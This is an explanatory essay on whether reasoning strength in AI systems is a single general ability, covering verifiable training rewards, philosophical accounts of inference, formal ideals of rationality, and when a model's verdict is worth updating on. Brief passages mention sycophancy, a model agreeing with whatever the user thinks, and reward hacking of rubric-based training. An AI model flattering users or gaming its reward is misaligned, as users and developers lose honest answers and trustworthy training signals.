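# What a strong reasoner is, and whether reasoning strength is one thing in AI systems

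## The question and the terms it needs

Reasoning strength is a supposed general ability to draw good conclusions in subjects as different as algebra, law and ethics. Whether AI systems have this ability matters most to people who ask them questions and cannot check the answers.

Suppose a user asks an AI model whether an argument is sound, meaning that the conclusion follows and the premises are true. The argument is that nobody can wrong a person who does not yet exist, and people owe duties only to those they can wrong, so nobody owes anything to people who do not yet exist. The model, which has an excellent record in mathematics, replies that the argument is unsound because one can wrong people who are not yet born, and it gives a fluent paragraph of reasons. The user has never studied philosophy and cannot tell good reasons of this sort from bad ones, so the only evidence they have for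 trusting the answer is the model's record in a different subject.

People faced this problem long before AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can sensibly decide which specialists to believe, and stressed that much depends on facts about the speaker. Someone who has never assessed a difficult mathematical claim has better reason to accept it from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old child. The user's position is more awkward, because it is like hearing the professor make a claim about ethics, where skill in mathematics may not carry over.

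Scott Alexander raised this cross-subject version of the problem in *The General Factor Of Correctness*, a 2015 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined that some economists had held the then-fringe view that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, and that archaeology later proved them right. He asked whether someone who knows no economics should now trust their economic theories. If there is a skill of judging competing claims, it should carry over from archaeology to economics. Alexander was only half serious, and he listed more ordinary possible explanations for a good record, including a high IQ, a good education and deference to expert opinion.

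### How a model learns to answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by running an immense quantity of text through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, rather than by writing its rules by hand. When the network predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training text contains good and bad arguments, and the network picks up patterns from both. Developers then train it further to make it useful for particular purposes.

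One way to do so is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. For algebra, an example might be a problem with a worked solution written by a person or a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without worked solutions. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks each result, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the kinds of output that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and it gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for any other. A checker v takes a problem x and a response y and returns v(x, y) = 1 or 0. This signal is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is also narrow, a drawback that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*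 (2026), a statistical review, notes alongside the method's strengths. If the checker looks only at the final number, a muddled derivation that reaches it by luck gets the full reward. The model also has no success to learn from on a problem it never solves.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, sits high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and forces every line to fit. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects the pencil and the candle because height and drowning have little to do with either, and settles on a coffee bean. The term "reasoning model" describes how a model was trained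 and doesn't guarantee that it reasons well, since a chain of thought can wander or repeat itself. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as part of the training of every major general-purpose model, so the term no longer picks out a special class of product. The broader word "reasoner" covers any person or system that draws conclusions from information and arguments.

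The excellent record in the user's case would normally consist of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A simple one might have a few hundred multiple-choice chemistry questions, with a model's score being the share it answers correctly. Scores can overstate a model's ability, for instance when the test questions were in its training text. The same model's scores can also vary considerably from one task to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", because a system that excels on hard tests may fail at something basic, and doubts that a single metric can capture them.

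### Questions with and without an answer key

The argument about future generations contains different kinds of questions. One is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. This is a checkable question, meaning that somebody can verify the answer by proof, by test or by waiting to see what happens, and here a few lines of logic are enough. Another is whether it is possible to wrong a person who does not yet exist, which is a conceptual question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, use that term for questions that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. Their standard examples are ethics, free will and consciousness. Their standard contrast is mathematics, including its unsolved problems, because mathematicians agree on what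 would count as a proof.

Many subjects mix the two. For example, we can use mathematics to check whether a list of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself, but not to decide which requirements the rule ought to meet.

A question is "checkable" if someone can verify the answer, even if the person asking cannot. The user could not verify a hard theorem either, but a mathematician could, and mathematicians or their software have probably marked thousands of the model's earlier answers. No specialist can do the same for the premise about unborn people. Philosophers know the arguments far better than the user does, but they have no answer key. Other questions are checkable in principle but take too long to check in practice. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which someone can propose in a moment but would need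 years to test.

Training needs feedback, so the difference between the two kinds of question affects the models themselves. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It helps if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, if a check takes seconds, if many checks can run at once, if the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and if the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. A competition problem in mathematics meets nearly all of these conditions once somebody has written down the answer, and a machine can then mark any number of attempts. "Law" is a strong word for the evidence, though. Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed and that most of them were easy to verify, but also that benchmarks without these properties would struggle to become popular.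 Tasks that are hard to verify have therefore had little chance to count against the rule.

The mechanism is still plausible, as the premise about unborn people shows. Philosophers disagree about that premise, and reading a reply to it carefully takes minutes. The experts who rated arguments for Cooper and colleagues typically needed 5 to 15 minutes for even a short one. Two competent readers may give the same reply different marks, and a reader may reward elegance without noticing. SFT doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs people to write exemplary answers, and exemplary reasoning is much harder to write than to rate. That difficulty shaped the method in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that, because training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, models are typically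 worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. Many kinds of work are affected. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, contrasts "building" (coding, engineering, laboratory research) with "understanding" (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy), and suggests that building typically has better empirical feedback.

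Feedback on conceptual questions is scarce, but some exists. Developers can reward the answers that human judges prefer. They can also write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for quality, and reward responses that meet it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys work that uses rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can mark an answer right or wrong. But a rubric only approximates what its writers want. For example, an essay on whether anyone can wrong the unborn could meet every criterion and still reach a false conclusion. A rubric can also become easier to exploit as a model adapts to the reward, which is the central problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

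### Reliability, and where it comes from

The user has to decide how far to update, which means changing the probability of a claim after learning something, here the model's verdict. Suppose the user gave the argument an even chance of being sound. The verdict "unsound" should lower that probability only if the model gives this verdict more often to unsound arguments than to sound ones. The likelihood ratio compares those two rates. A model that calls every argument in ethics unsound gives the user no reason to update, however well it scores in algebra. Neither does a model that agrees with whatever the user seems to think. That failing, called sycophancy, can make an otherwise better model a worse judge of arguments if its developers have trained it harder to please.

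Two questions need separate answers. The first is what would make a judgment reliable enough to be worth updating on. The second is whether one ability produces that reliability across domains, where a domain is a class of questions that share subject matter and standards of success. A model might be reliable in both mathematics and ethics for unrelated reasons, say because its developers paid for good training in each. Its verdict on the argument would then deserve some trust, but not because of its record in mathematics. Or a single ability might underlie everything the model does and still fall short in ethics, because ethics demands more of it. Goldman makes the related point that a person who holds slightly fewer false beliefs than a badly mistaken public is not thereby an expert. Similarly, a model could be better at ethics than all its rivals and still be a poor guide.

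Some proposals for using AI depend heavily on strong reasoning having a common source across subjects. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes the researcher Carl Shulman's proposal to build several very capable AI systems that take different approaches to reasoning, find out which does best on questions with verifiable answers, and then trust that one on philosophy. The user with the mathematics record is trying a small version of the same plan. Bentham's Bulldog finds the plan promising but concedes that it might fail, because good reasoning in philosophy may differ from good reasoning on verifiable questions, and ethics may depend heavily on starting from the right intuitions.

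### What "single" could mean

The claim that reasoning strength is one thing has at least three readings, and people slide between them.

Reasoning strength is single in the statistical sense if test scores in different subjects rise and fall together, so that models that do well in algebra also tend to do well in law and ethics. It is single in the causal sense if one underlying ability inside the models produces the good performance in every subject. That ability might be keeping track of which claims depend on which, whether in a proof, a contract or a moral argument. Reasoning strength is single in the practical sense if training a model in one subject improves its reasoning in all the others, so that drilling it in algebra also improves its legal and ethical reasoning.

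Scores can move together even when neither of the other claims is true. Suppose three firms each build a model, and a model's skill in a subject depends only on practice in that subject. Each model starts at 40 points in every subject and gains 10 points in a subject for every thousand practice problems in it. Firm A buys 1,000 problems in each subject, firm B buys 2,000, and firm C, the richest, buys 3,000. Later, firm A buys 2,000 more problems in algebra alone.

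| Model | Algebra | Law | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Firm B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Firm C | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Firm A, after extra algebra | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Across the three original models, scores in any two subjects are perfectly correlated, so a model's algebra score predicts its ethics score exactly. But the models have three separate skills, and the scores are linked by the size of the firms' budgets, which is a factor outside the models. Firm A's extra algebra training leaves its model's law and ethics scores unchanged, so the old pattern no longer predicts them. A user who relied on that pattern would see the new algebra score of 70 and expect 70 in ethics, but the model scores 50. Since mathematics is among the easiest subjects in which to give a model extra training, the user in the opening case could realistically make this mistake.

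Besides budgets, a few outliers can produce such a pattern. Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay describes a person who lives in a delusional world and is therefore wrong about everything. If a survey includes a few such people, correctness in one field will correlate with correctness in another, even if the two are unrelated among everyone else. A few very weak models in a comparison could have the same effect.

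The causal claim can also be true when the practical one is false. Eyesight helps people read maps, thread needles and spot birds, but a month of threading needles makes them better at handling thread without improving their eyesight. Similarly, a model might have one underlying ability that algebra drills don't improve, even as its algebra score rises because it has become familiar with algebra. If the drills did raise its scores in every subject, that would be good evidence of something shared, though it might be as modest as a habit of rereading the question.

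A developer who hopes to improve a model's ethical reasoning through mathematics needs the practical claim to be true. The user only needs good judgment in mathematics to be correlated with good judgment in ethics among models like this one, for whatever reason. But checking this requires someone to grade the ethics answers, and the conceptual questions have no answer key.

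## What a strong reasoner is

Finding out whether good judgment in mathematics goes with good judgment in ethics requires first defining good judgment. Four imaginary characters help with this, because each has something that people easily mistake for strong reasoning.

- A theorem prover is a computer program that searches for formal proofs. Every step it takes is valid.
- A scholar has memorised the accepted answers to thousands of questions in their field but cannot derive any of them.
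- A debater can make a good case for whichever side of a motion they draw from a hat.
- A crank believes that a secret committee fixes every election, and has an explanation for every awkward fact, so none of their beliefs contradict one another.

Few people would call any of them a strong reasoner without some qualification, and a good definition should explain why.

### Logic and changing one's mind

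Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and that it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Logic concerns which statements follow from which, so he considered it a mistake to think of reasoning as applied logic. People tend to think of it that way, which makes the theorem prover the most tempting candidate for a strong reasoner.

The argument about future generations shows the difference. Its conclusion, that we owe nothing to people who do not yet exist, follows from its two premises, so nobody can consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion. But someone who believes the premises and finds the conclusion absurd can give up a premise instead, and logic alone does not determine which one to give up.

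Harman also pointed out that beliefs have endless trivial consequences, such as 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, and that filling a finite memory with them would be irrational. It can even be rational to hold inconsistent beliefs. Someone who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs but has no time to find its source may do best to live with it and keep it isolated. And a sensible person believes that at least one of their beliefs is false, which means their beliefs cannot all be true.

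In *Change in View* (1986), Harman connected implication to reasoning with a deliberately weak principle: if a person's beliefs immediately imply a claim, that can be a reason to believe it. He also doubted that logic has any special authority over reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* illustrates this doubt with the example of someone who believes that a thing is red. That person ought to believe that it is coloured, although "it is coloured" does not follow from "it is red" by logical form.

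"Change of view" is too narrow a definition of all reasoning, because reasoning need not change any beliefs. Wright (2012) observed that people also infer from suppositions, including ones they think false, to see where they lead. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, and the debater does it routinely. The definition still captures what the theorem prover lacks, since a program that derives consequences from fixed axioms never has to evaluate whether to abandon one.

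Harman's own account of good belief revision handles the crank less well. He thought a reasoner should change their view as little as necessary while making it more coherent, largely by explaining more and leaving less unexplained. The crank does well by this standard because they give up almost nothing and can explain everything.

### Whether a reasoner must see the connection

Beliefs can also change without reasoning, for example after a blow to the head. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asked what distinguishes inference from one thought merely causing another. He imagined a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes a thought about how much suffering there is in the world. Although the first thought directly causes the second, the man has not inferred anything, because he does not take the first to support the second. Boghossian's Taking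 Condition therefore requires that a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that.

Boghossian considered someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic, with no steps in between. The theorem is true, but an ordinary person who does not know the proof cannot see the axioms as supporting it, so the leap does not look like an inference. The scholar is in the same position with every memorised answer. They can still reason about textbooks, inferring that an answer is probably right because the textbook gives it and is usually right.

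The condition is hard to spell out, as Boghossian admitted. If "taking" means having a belief about premises and conclusions, the condition seems to rule out children as reasoners. In his example, a boy called Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. Luke decides that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, so his friend must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may well have no concept of a premise.

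Explaining inference may also lead to an infinite regress, as Lewis Carroll illustrated in an 1895 story. A tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to conclude Z, which follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, "if A and B, then Z", but it still refuses, so he needs another premise, and so on forever. Treating the connection as a rule rather than a premise does not obviously help. To apply the rule "immediately answer every email that calls for an answer", a person must apparently recognise that a particular email calls for an answer and conclude that they should reply, which is already an inference.

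McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argued that these difficulties are not worth accepting, because everything the condition explains has a simpler explanation. For instance, it would be very odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while also judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposed that any account of inference should explain this kind of oddness. McHugh and Way replied that this oddness shows at most that a reasoner must not think the premises fail to support the conclusion. Luke meets that weaker requirement, since he has no view on whether his premises support his conclusion.

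The critics have the better case against the Taking Condition as a requirement on all reasoning. Boghossian himself later described quick everyday inferences that seem to involve no such state of taking, though an adult could produce the thought if asked. A more modest idea in his original paper survives the criticism, namely that when a conclusion simply comes to someone, full rationality requires them to be able to explain how they reached it and decide whether to endorse it.

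Neither version separates good reasoning from bad. Boghossian wanted his definition to allow bad reasoning, and the crank satisfies it because they sincerely take each fact to support the committee's existence.

### Process and results in machines

The dispute over whether a machine has to satisfy a condition like Boghossian's is partly about the word "reasoning". Millière and Buckner note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that demanding accounts take reasoning to consist of changes in beliefs and intentions. On these accounts, language models cannot reason if they have neither, however good their answers are.

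Other philosophers want an account that covers unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that inference is at its core a transition between language-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the system. On accounts of this kind, the same procedure must work whatever the subject. A system that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned one association, while a system that gets from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" can do so for cats, contracts or galaxies. A theorem prover clearly has procedures of the second kind, though it is debatable whether its symbols are mental representations.

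The evidence on language models is mixed. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to trace chains of variables in computer programs. The network first relied on shallow shortcuts and later developed a mechanism that worked regardless of the names and values. In models trained on ordinary text, other researchers found a general mechanism for syllogisms, but conflicting knowledge about the world could override it. People similarly accept an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion.

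A chain of thought does not settle the question either. Its steps can have little to do with whether the final answer is right, and Millière and Buckner report that models can even improve when trained on invalid or nonsensical steps.

Counting correct answers is not enough to identify a strong reasoner, because a machine could in principle give them without reasoning. The standard example is Blockhead, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a list of all possible exchanges. No such machine could exist, however, because a real system can store only so much. If it depends on stored answers, it will fail on questions that its memory does not cover.

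Anyone deciding whether to trust a machine can define its strength by results, provided that the questions are new to it. Its reasoning process matters as evidence of how it will do on questions that nobody has tried yet. For example, in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write and check proofs in abstract logic, where a program can inspect every step. Models often wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation, which a test of final answers alone would miss.

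| Character | Takes premises to support conclusions | Uses procedures that work for any content | Is right on familiar questions | Is right on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Doubtful | Yes | In formal logic | In formal logic |
| Scholar | Not for memorised answers | Not for memorised answers | Yes | No |
| Debater | Yes | Yes | Depends on the side drawn | Depends on the side drawn |
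| Crank | Yes | Yes | Not about elections | Not about elections |

The debater may understand arguments better than anyone else on the list. But their side is drawn from a hat and they then find premises to support it, so the evidence has no influence on which side they defend. For the same reason, an AI system that is good at persuading people need not be a strong reasoner. The debater might still be an excellent reasoner if they privately work out which side was right.

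Knowledge is harder to separate from reasoning, because most problems require some of both. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is possible exactly when the network has no loop of odd length. Someone who knows this theorem can answer no as soon as they spot such a loop, while someone who doesn't has to work it out. There is nothing wrong with using the theorem, but the quick answer is poor evidence of how well that person would do without one.

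Intelligence is usually a broader notion than reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, explains that in a leading psychological theory, reasoning is one of several broad abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, with a general factor above them all. On this approach, the meaning of "reasoning" depends partly on how it relates to those other abilities, and those relations could be different in machines.

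### Mathematical ideals

Several formal theories precisely describe an ideal or near-ideal reasoner. The oldest ideal is Bayesian coherence. A coherent reasoner gives each claim a probability, keeps the probabilities consistent with one another, and updates the odds on a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

The crank can follow this rule perfectly. If they start with odds of a million to one in favor of the secret committee existing, and find evidence a thousand times more probable if it does not exist, their odds fall to a thousand to one, which still leaves them 99.9% sure. They have made no mistake in the calculation, and coherence places very few limits on the odds a reasoner starts with.

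Coherence is also impossible for any reasoner of limited size. Harman argued that the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, and a full set of beliefs needs a probability for each. Worse, a coherent reasoner has to be certain of every logical truth, including theorems nobody has proved.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an ideal for reasoners who need time to think. It uses an imagined market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The reasoner meets the ideal if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices must therefore come to reflect any pattern that such a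 strategy could exploit.

For example, if nobody has calculated a distant digit of π and no fast method reveals a pattern, the probability assigned to "this digit is 7" should settle near 10%. A theorem prover would give no probability until it finished its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet their standard, and that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. But the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and the guarantees concern the long run, so they do not show that its probabilities are good at any particular time.

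Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any agent whatever. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula is a definition rather than a test. It also measures success in getting rewards, which takes more than reasoning.

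*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other a million, the first is more intelligent by this standard, assuming it did not start with more built-in chess knowledge. Applying the definition still requires someone to choose the range of tasks.

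### Why a ranking needs a weighting

That choice is unavoidable. Suppose two programs are given the sequence 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next digit, which is either 0 or 1. One always predicts that the pattern will continue, and the other always predicts that it will break. If every possible sequence is equally likely, half of those that begin 1, 1, 1 continue with 1 and half with 0, so each program is right half the time. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves a general version of this "no-free-lunch" result. Averaged over all possible patterns with equal weight, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, including methods that seem idiotic.

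One method can therefore be better than another only for some weighting of problems. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes the weighting explicit by defining a model's generality as its expected performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q. The choice of Q can reverse a ranking. A model that scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in ethics averages 80 if mathematics has three quarters of the weight, but 60 if ethics does. A rival that scores 70 in both averages 70 either way, so it ranks below the first model under the first weighting and above it under the second.

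Legg and Hutter's formula sets its weights by simplicity, measured by program length, so the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or in their terms a reference machine. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, but because the weights are powers of two, a difference of 30 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a billion.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to score as highly as possible on the measure. AIXI gets the top score with one choice of machine but scores close to the bottom with another. Any agent that a computer could run scores close to the top with some choice of machine. They also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent does at least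 as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, so we can't avoid choosing a machine by looking for an agent that is best everywhere.

People who want a general ranking have two decent replies. The first is that some patterns are more likely than others in the real world. Most of the sequences in Wolpert's average are noise, and a method that fails on noise but works on weather, law and arithmetic is better for every purpose anyone has. The second is that the machines on which AIXI performs badly have strange assumptions built into them, and most people would consider them unnatural. It is reasonable to call a programming language unnatural, but Leike and Hutter's result shows that this reply depends heavily on what "natural" means, and there is no agreed definition.

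If models that do better in one subject tend to do better in the others, as Spearman's theory of a general factor would predict, most sensible ways of weighting the subjects will produce similar rankings. Researchers have to find out from the scores whether models follow this pattern.

### Intelligence and rationality in people

Psychologists have asked whether the crank's problem is simply a lack of intelligence. Much of the evidence concerns myside bias, the tendency to judge claims in favour of one's existing opinions or interests. Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability*, tested more than 1,400 university students. For instance, they asked smokers and non-smokers to rate a disputed factual claim about smoking, and measured bias as the gap between the groups' ratings. If intelligence protected people from this bias, the gap should have been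 smaller among the more able students, but across eight comparisons they found very little sign of this. University students vary less in ability than the general population, which makes such an effect harder to see, but a strong effect should still have been visible.

Other failures of rationality do go with lower intelligence. *The Rationality Quotient* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2016) presented the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a set of 20 subtests on topics such as probability, scientific reasoning and overconfidence. In a sample of more than 700 people, total scores correlated at about 0.7 with a measure of cognitive ability, which means the two shared about half their variation (0.7 squared). This is a lot of overlap for a test meant to measure what intelligence tests leave out, as critics have pointed out.

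In *Understanding the Relationship between Rationality and Intelligence*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2023) used a latent-variable analysis of 331 people, which estimates what several tests have in common and sets aside the errors peculiar to each. They found a common ability behind some of their rationality tests, but not all of them. It correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, which is strong but leaves about 70% of the variation unshared. They also linked the common ability to attention control, the capacity to stay focused and resist distraction, so part of the difference between good and bad performance may come from a quite ordinary mental ability.

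Clever people are on the whole better at avoiding errors in probability or logic. But the failing that makes someone a crank is partiality to their own side, and clever people seem to be about as prone to that as everyone else.

### A working definition

A strong reasoner is one that draws, weighs and revises conclusions well on problems it has not met before. Drawing conclusions means getting from information to what it supports, whether by proof or by probable inference. A theorem prover does this very well, but only within formal logic. Weighing means judging how plausible the premises are and how much each consideration counts, including those on the other side. Revising means giving up a belief when the evidence against it becomes good enough, even if the reasoner is attached to the belief and it fits with everything else they think. Cranks fail to do this, as do debaters while they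 are on stage.

Requiring new problems excludes the scholar. A problem is new if the reasoner cannot solve it by recalling the answer or slightly adapting a remembered solution. The reasoner may use any amount of background knowledge, but a fair comparison between two reasoners must account for how much each has.

Reasoning "well" means reaching conclusions that tend to be right, or at least better supported than the alternatives, by the standards of the domain. How well a model reasons depends on which problems are counted and how much weight each gets, so a claim that one model reasons better than another is incomplete unless it specifies the problems. The definition does not require consciousness, or beliefs in the full human sense, and a machine can meet it to any degree. It also does not assume that drawing, weighing and revising conclusions improve together. A developer could train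 a model to write flawless proofs, and the model could still fail to revise its conclusions when given good reason to.

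## When a judgment is worth updating on

A user can learn from a model's verdicts without knowing how the model reasons. By Bayes' rule, a verdict's likelihood ratio determines how far the user should update their odds.

### The size of the update

Let C be a claim and J the event that a reasoner judges it true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim after the judgment:

P(C | J) = P(J | C) × P(C) / P(J).

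The formula for P(not C | J), the probability that the claim is false, also has P(J) at the bottom. Dividing one formula by the other therefore cancels P(J) and leaves

P(C | J) / P(not C | J) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(J | C) / P(J | not C)].

On the left are the odds on the claim after the judgment. They equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7, and asks a model whether it is true. The model labels 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones "true", so that label has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the model labels this claim "true", the odds become 12 to 7, a probability of about 0.63. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 are true and 700 are false. The model labels 240 of the true ones and 140 of the false ones "true", so 240 of the 380 claims with that label, or 63%, are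 true.

A careless model labels 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones "true". Its ratio is 1.2, so a "true" verdict from it raises the user's probability only from 0.30 to about 0.34. A "false" verdict lowers the probability to about 0.10 if it comes from the careful model, but only to about 0.26 if it comes from the careless one.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio. A model that labels every claim false would label 70% of these 1,000 claims correctly, while the careless model would label only 53% correctly. Yet the first model has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the model that labels every argument in ethics unsound.

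The two rates also describe a class of claims, so the user has to decide which class their own claim belongs to. A model could do very well on biology as a whole but badly on the questions biologists disagree about. If the user's claim is about one of those questions, the rates for biology as a whole will make the verdict look like stronger evidence than it is.

### Copies that share their mistakes

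A user can get more evidence by asking several models. If three models each have a ratio of 4 and their errors are independent, three verdicts of "true" multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the user's probability from 0.30 to 0.96.

Three copies that share every error provide no more evidence than one, because once one has answered, the user already knows what the others will say. All three answer "true" for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so the ratio for their unanimous verdict is still 4 and the user should stop at 0.63.

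Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the three models give a single shared answer to half of all questions and answer the other half independently, and the user cannot tell which half a question belongs to. The chance that all three answer "true" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656 for a true claim and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 for a false one. The ratio is about 6.3, much closer to the 4 for a single model than to the 64 for three independent ones.

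*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula in which N voters, with a correlation of ρ between any two votes, count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. Three perfectly correlated copies count as one vote, and a hundred voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two.

Even an unlimited number of models may not help much if their errors are correlated. In a theoretical setup from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation between scores is 0.5, the majority of an infinitely large group is still wrong about 12% of the time. The majority's verdict then has a likelihood ratio of about 7.5, compared with 16 for two independent models that agree.

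Models from different developers are not independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, every pair of models did so more often than the roughly 13% expected by chance. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so someone who consults only the best models gets less independent evidence than the number of models suggests.

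*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors explain why the vote did not help, but it did worse than the best model because weaker models also outvoted that model on some questions it got right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence that the models collectively had the knowledge to answer them, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include a correct one about 98.7% of the time.

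Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains that faulty derivations in an open-ended problem can lead to many different answers while sound ones lead to the same answer, so the right answer can get the most votes even if each attempt is usually wrong. This does not help when the question is whether an argument is sound, because the mistaken models all give the same wrong verdict.

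### Calibration and discrimination

Some reasoners give probabilities instead of verdicts. They are calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities. They discriminate well if they give true claims higher probabilities than false ones.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) show that calibrated forecasts can differ in usefulness, using the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days when the second forecaster says 50%. But the second forecaster's predictions don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

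The Brier score distinguishes the perfect forecaster from the one who always says 50%. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The perfect forecaster scores 0, and the other scores 0.25.

The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, both calculated by grouping days by forecast. The calibration part measures the squared gap between each group's forecast and how often it rained on those days. The refinement part measures how much the outcomes vary within each group, and is low when the forecaster discriminates well. For the forecaster who always says 50%, the calibration part is 0 and the refinement part is 0.25.

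A forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry day is badly calibrated, because it always rains when they say 75%. But the refinement part of their score is 0, and their total score is only 0.0625, much better than that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Anyone who notices the pattern can read "75%" as certain rain and "25%" as certain dry weather, and get a perfect forecast.

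A forecaster can therefore often repair poor calibration. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast removes the calibration part of the score in the long run, whatever the weather does. Relabelling cannot fix poor discrimination, because giving the 50% forecasts a new number doesn't separate the rainy days from the dry ones. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather, which makes calibration look even weaker as a sign of expertise.

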